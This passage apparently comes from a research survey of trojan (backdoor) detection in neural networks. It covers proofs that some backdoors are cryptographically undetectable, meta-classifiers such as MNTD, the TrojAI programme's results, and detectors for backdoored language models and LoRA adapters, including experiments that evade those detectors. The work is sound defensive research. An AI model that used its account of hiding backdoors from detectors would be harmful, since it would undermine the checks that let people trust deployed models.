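One of their results applies to any classifier and to a defender with black-box access, as in MNTD. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, an attacker can add a trojan so that no efficient defender can find even one input on which the trojaned network and the original give different answers. MNTD's queries would then produce the same outputs from both networks,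 so both would get the same score. A detector like MNTD could not learn to recognise such a trojan from the network's outputs, however many shadow models the defender trained.

The attacker in this result alters a trained classifier directly instead of training the trojan into it. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the alteration from a defender who can read the parameters, so a method like those that won the Trojan Detection Challenge might still find it.

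Their other main result covers defenders who see everything, including the parameters and training data. It applies to a much narrower range of models, namely networks with one hidden layer in which the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output layer is trained. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Another version, for networks that use the common ReLU activation function, assumes that a faint planted pattern in random data is hard to find. Under these assumptions, no efficient detector can distinguish the trojaned network from a clean one.

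Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept because developers normally go on to train all of a network's layers, and the proof does not show that the trojan would survive this training. They also doubt that data poisoning, the usual way to make a trojan, could be undetectable in this sense, citing the success of the Spectral Signatures approach against it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the full-access result to deep networks. Their guarantee is also stronger in one respect, since even a detector with unlimited computing time does almost no better than guessing. The trojaned and clean networks have almost the same probability distribution. The trojan is unusual because it lets the attacker make very different inputs produce almost the same output. The paper uses cryptographic assumptions only to show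 that nobody else can do this.

The later layers of these networks can be trained, within limits on how much they stretch or shrink differences between inputs. But the first layer must be random and frozen, so this result doesn't cover ordinary end-to-end training either. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite a new result by another team on trojans that no efficient detector can find in pre-trained image classifiers. Those classifiers are closer to the networks people download, although the result rests on a different assumption.

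Partly because of the 2022 results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a different task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their defender has full access to the model and must decide whether one particular input is the trigger. This is closer to monitoring a network in use than to inspecting it beforehand, as MNTD does.

They set this up as a game. The attacker starts with a clean function $f$, and chance picks a trigger $x^*$. The attacker then chooses a trojaned function $f^*$, from the same class of functions, that gives a different answer on the trigger and almost always agrees with $f$ elsewhere:

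$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with its trigger, and must decide which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it could hide the trojan too easily.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if and only if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs on which the trojan changes the answer, is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If $d$ is 1,000, the trojan must change the answer on far fewer than one input in a thousand for the defender to win this often.

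Rarer trojans are easier to catch if the class of functions is limited, because a function in that class that departs from $f$ so rarely has to be a strange one. The defender can learn a new function from samples of the suspect function's behaviour, which will probably contain no triggered inputs, and check whether the new function and the suspect function agree on the input being tested. The defender repeats this process and takes a majority vote to make the result reliable.

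Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with limited time can defend any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. They also show that no efficient defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a strong form of program scrambling) exist. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the trojan in their proof, and much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, simply by being hard to understand. A defender who has the training data and a record of the training process might still find the trigger.

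In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a theorem about trojans planted by ordinary data poisoning. It assumes that the rule deciding which inputs count as triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A defender with full access to the model, and with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, can then reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the attacker planted it. This is because poisoning works only if the training algorithm learns the rule from labelled examples, and the defender can run the same algorithm on their own examples. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

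Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the rule was easy to learn, the trojaned models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was hard to learn, both accuracies stayed within two percentage points of chance.

The theorem does not help much with MNTD's task of detecting trojans, because it is about reconstructing a trigger rule. It assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and anyone who has those already knows that there is a trojan. Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples from the trojaned model alone, by trigger inversion. This needed more samples but worked for triggers that required up to eight separate strings of text. With ten strings, most runs failed. For trojans made by ordinary poisoning, none of these papers proves that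 an efficient detector must exist, or that an attacker can always escape one.

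## Later meta-classifiers and the TrojAI programme

Most meta-classifiers after MNTD are also trained on labelled examples of clean and trojaned networks, but they use a network's parameters instead of its outputs. Two of the winning methods in the 2022 challenge did this. Some later detectors still used outputs, and in a few tests they did better than those that used parameters.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

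The most similar method to MNTD, *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019), was published four months earlier. It used the same approach, with up to ten learned images as queries. The main difference is in the training examples, for which Kolouri and colleagues made 20 small patches by hand instead of using jumbo learning. They used ten patches for the training networks and the other ten for the test networks. Their networks were also more accurate than MNTD's, with the trojaned ones classifying 79.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 61% for MNTD's clean target models.

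With ten learned images, the AUC was 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 90% or 96% on traffic signs, depending on the architecture, and 92% on Tiny-ImageNet. With ten images of random noise, it was 86% on MNIST but only 54% to 59% on the other datasets, so most of the performance came from learning the inputs, as in MNTD. The detector was sensitive to the size of the trigger. After training on patches of 7 × 7 pixels, it scored 83% on patches of 5 × 5, and 80% when the sizes were swapped.

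An attacker with full access to Kolouri and colleagues' detector could evade it. The outputs of the evasive networks still differed from those of clean ones, as did the outputs of the networks that drove MNTD's AUC towards 0. Kolouri and colleagues did not vary how long the networks trained, so their results don't show whether their detector shares MNTD's weakness to changes in training length.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

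Kolouri and colleagues made their own test networks, as Xu and colleagues had. In the US government's TrojAI programme, the teams that built detectors did not make the test networks. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020 and paid several teams to build detectors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how NIST tested the detectors.

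NIST trained 19,264 networks for 27 datasets, about half of them trojaned. The smallest were malware detectors and game-playing agents with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the teams received some labelled networks for training and submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST ran these on networks the teams had never seen, on machines without internet access, and published the scores. Teams therefore couldn't use the test networks to set their thresholds, which MNTD's released code does. They could submit again after seeing their scores, which left some room for tuning to the test set, but in most rounds NIST kept another set of networks in reserve.

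These conditions favour meta-classifiers because the labelled networks usually came from the same source as the test networks, whereas a defender using MNTD has to train shadow models on a small amount of data.

### A linear classifier on the weights

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the size of the weights did not distinguish trojaned from clean ResNet image classifiers in a TrojAI round. They were testing the idea that a trojaned network should have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. They measured each layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only 50% of the time.

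However, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) did better when given the norm of each layer separately, labelling 64% of held-out networks correctly. The norms evidently hold some information about trojans, but not in the way the simple idea predicts, and Huster and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong explanation for why the method works.

Their main detector treats every single weight as a possible clue. It needs labelled networks with the same architecture as the target, and works in five steps:

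1. Subtract the weights of a reference model. Most TrojAI networks started from a public pre-trained network, so the subtraction leaves only what later training changed.
2. Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation, so that all tensors are on the same scale.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best predict the labels of held-out training networks.
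4. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 weights that best separate the training networks one at a time.
5. Train a logistic regression on these 1,000 numbers, which adds them up with learned coefficients and converts the sum into a probability.

The fourth step scores weight $k$ by the distance of its own AUC from chance:

$$\sigma_k = \left|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5\right|$$

A weight with an AUC of 10% therefore counts as much as one with 90%. However, a useless weight can score well by chance. With 50 clean and 50 trojaned networks, the AUC of a useless weight has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the luckiest of ten million independent useless weights would reach about 80%. This is why the withheld test networks are essential for judging a method like this.

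Another difficulty is that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units with incoming weights 3 and 1. Swapping the units, along with their outgoing connections, changes the order to 1 and 3 but leaves the network's function the same. A classifier that uses the position of each weight would receive different inputs for the two equivalent networks. Huster and colleagues therefore tested a version that sorts the weights in each tensor by size, so that both networks give (1, 3). Sorting preserves the distribution of the weights but removes their original positions.

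The table shows the AUC on NIST's withheld networks, with the best competing entry on the leaderboard at the time.

| TrojAI round | Unsorted | Sorted | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 11, image classification | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 13, object detection | 52% | 53% | 93% |
| 14, game-playing agents | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15, question answering | 97% | 81% | 99% |
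| 16, game-playing agents | 89% | 87% | 100% |

Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while most competitors adapted theirs. The method still required separate labelled networks and a separate classifier for each new architecture. In round 9, which combined three language tasks with three architectures, there were only about 23 training networks per classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the released test networks to the training set, the average AUC on the reserve networks was 77%.

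The clear failure was round 13, where the linear classifier did no better than chance on test networks that had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. MNTD had the same kind of failure in the re-tests, but the linear classifier failed despite reading weights and having real labelled examples from NIST.

Huster and colleagues also tried their method on the networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. These networks were trained from random weights, so they had no common reference model. Huster and colleagues trained the detector on 90% of the labelled networks and tested it on the rest.

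| Dataset and architecture | Unsorted (AUC) | Sorted (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 44% | 90% |

MNTD's AUC in the challenge was 63.4%, though on different test networks. Huster and colleagues cite MNTD but don't compare their method with it. The possible confound in the organisers' training procedures also applies to Huster and colleagues' figures.

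A smaller experiment by Huster and colleagues partly addresses the worry about narrow training examples. They trained 400 networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger, then trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUC was 83% to 100% with sorting and 45% to 63% without it. The weight signature can therefore carry over to an unseen trigger if the architecture and task stay the same.

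### Weight analysis against trigger inversion

Other TrojAI teams also analysed weights. A team from the research institute ICSI summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics, such as the mean, norms and singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions), and trained standard classifiers on them. The detector's AUC was between 95% and 99% in five rounds, but 75% in round 13 and 72% in a later malware round. In most rounds it processed all the networks in well under an hour.

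A team from the University of California San Diego found that trojans can leave a signature in a network's final-layer weights. If a trigger sends every input to one class, that class must accept a much wider range of internal features than the others. In common architectures, the final-layer weights for that class then add up to an unusually large total, which a standard outlier test can detect. This explanation covers only trojans with a single target label, so it would not account for MNTD's success on all-to-all attacks.

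Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller networks when the defender has a reference set. On large networks, the trojan's signature in the weights becomes too faint. The ICSI team saw detection accuracy fall as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type fixed. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, because a larger network also gives the classifier more features to fit. On question answering, Huster and colleagues also detected trojans more easily in two smaller language models than in RoBERTa. They attribute this to spare capacity, which can let a network store a trojan without disturbing much else.

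Trigger inversion was, in the final report's words, "arguably the most successful approach". The team led by Purdue University, which also developed K-Arm and DBS, had an AUC between 90% and 96% in eleven rounds on images and text. The team's advantage was clearest in round 13, where its detector ODSCAN reached 93%. Inversion can take a lot of computation. For object detectors, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per network, against a time limit of ten minutes, until the Purdue team found ways to narrow the search. Inversion is also vulnerable to adaptive attackers, since TrojAI researchers themselves designed trojans that evade such searches.

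A team from the research institute SRI combined the two approaches by testing each network on inputs with candidate triggers and training a meta-classifier on the results. In round 13, a classifier that used gradients of the weights on these inputs scored 51%, while one that used the network's misclassifications of them scored 76%. The higher score is far below ODSCAN's, but it means outputs still separated some trojaned networks from clean ones in a round where the linear weight classifier failed.

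Of the detectors in the final report, SRI's detector for game-playing agents is the most similar to MNTD. It measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to small changes in its observations, and feeds these sensitivities to a meta-classifier. In one example, seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to walk into it, but had no such effect on a trojaned agent. The detector reached an AUC of 99% in round 14 and, without retuning, 98% on the new environments of round 16. Reese and colleagues list it under trigger inversion, although it doesn't search for a trigger. Unlike MNTD, it needs gradients, so a defender with only black-box access could not use it.

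Reese and colleagues give no score for MNTD in their tables on weight analysis or trigger inversion, so the tables do not show how it would have ranked. They conclude that, across the field, a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that the teams needed a lot of work to adapt to each new domain.

### Natural trojans

All these scores depend on classing each network as either trojaned or clean. TrojAI found that clean networks often have weaknesses that work like trojans, and Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. A network may learn a wrong shortcut from its training data, for example that a cow always stands on grass. An attacker who finds the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

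Natural trojans cause false alarms in trigger inversion because the search finds a pattern that does change the network's answer, even though nobody planted it. The Purdue team's method Ex-Ray tries to tell natural trojans from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a network label deer as horses. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes real deer from real horses, and for the set through which the pattern acts. If the sets largely overlap, the pattern uses ordinary differences between the classes and is probably natural. Otherwise, someone probably planted it. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%, depending on the scanner and the test.

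The distinction between natural and inserted trojans may matter less to users than it does in scoring. Flagging a clean network that has a natural trojan counts as a false positive, even though an attacker could use that trojan. Natural trojans also make a meta-classifier's training labels less clear-cut, since some networks labelled clean behave partly like trojaned ones.

### Language models and their adapters

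TrojAI's results on large language models look better than its conclusions about them. For the first round on these models, the Purdue team built BAIT, which searches for the trojan's output instead of its trigger. A model trained to give a fixed hidden response learns to produce each word of that response after the previous one. BAIT places each word or word fragment in the vocabulary after many ordinary prompts, as a possible start of the response, and checks whether the model continues from it with unusually high probability. *ConfGuard* (2025) uses a similar signal while a model is running, since trojaned models produce their target text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

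BAIT and an SRI method that looks for unusually well-memorised text both reached an AUC of 100% in that round. The test set contained only 12 models. If half were trojaned, random scores would rank every trojaned model above every clean one about once in 924 tries, so the results are unlikely to be luck. But the trojans all used fixed random sentences as triggers and targets, which is what BAIT looks for. A trojan that makes a model write subtly faulty code has no such sentence to find. Reese and colleagues still regard large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

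Meta-classifiers for language models have mostly targeted LoRA adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a large base model without changing it, and public repositories host hundreds of thousands of them. *PEFTGuard* (2024), a classifier trained on adapter weights, detected several kinds of trojan in adapters for Llama 2 7B with 98.33% to 100% accuracy.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, scored 100% using only 20 numbers per adapter. The numbers describe the size of the adapter's changes to four matrices in one layer, how concentrated those changes are in a few directions, and whether they include extreme values. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression for each of three base models, on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, and tested it on 50 of each.

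The perfect score comes from a narrow test. The training and test adapters used the same two triggers, and the researchers tested each detector only on base models it had been trained on. Their analysis suggests that a detector would perform poorly on a new base model, because the most informative statistic was different for each one. The test set had only 50 clean adapters per base model, so zero false alarms is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. In a repository with 100,000 clean adapters, a 6% rate would mean 6,000 false alarms.

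Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested what happens when the base model changes. Lelle planted trojans in adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. One statistic, which measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies across its modules, perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, but Lelle calibrated and scored it on the same 34 adapters. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUC fell to 65%. That test included only four clean adapters, and the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the statistic may be useless there or merely much weaker. On Llama 3.2 1B, its AUC fell to 56%, although other weight statistics still gave 100% on six adapters.

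The threshold problem from the MNTD re-tests also appears in Lelle's results. When Lelle changed the adapters' rank, which sets how many parameters they have, the AUC stayed at 100%. But the threshold set at rank 16 caught no trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The problem is easier to fix here, because a defender can read an adapter's rank from its files and calibrate a threshold for each rank.

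A behavioural test transferred better between models. Lelle put a fixed set of phrases in front of prompts and measured how often, and how unevenly, they changed the adapter's answers. The threshold from the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama. The test depends on choosing phrases that resemble the trigger. When none did, the AUC on the small model fell from 100% to about 92%, and for a different trigger made of common words, one of the two measures failed completely. This makes the test narrower than MNTD, whose queries do not have to resemble the trigger.

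If the original base model is public, a defender can examine what changed without needing a collection of labelled trojans. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on trojaned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best one translates the main changes in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among its first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real defender would have to spot it in the lists, so the method is not yet a detector.

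Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had detected the extra training rather than the trojan. The same control would help show what the perfect scores on adapters measure. The researchers then tried two kinds of evasion. One hid trojans from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and the other hid them from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both.
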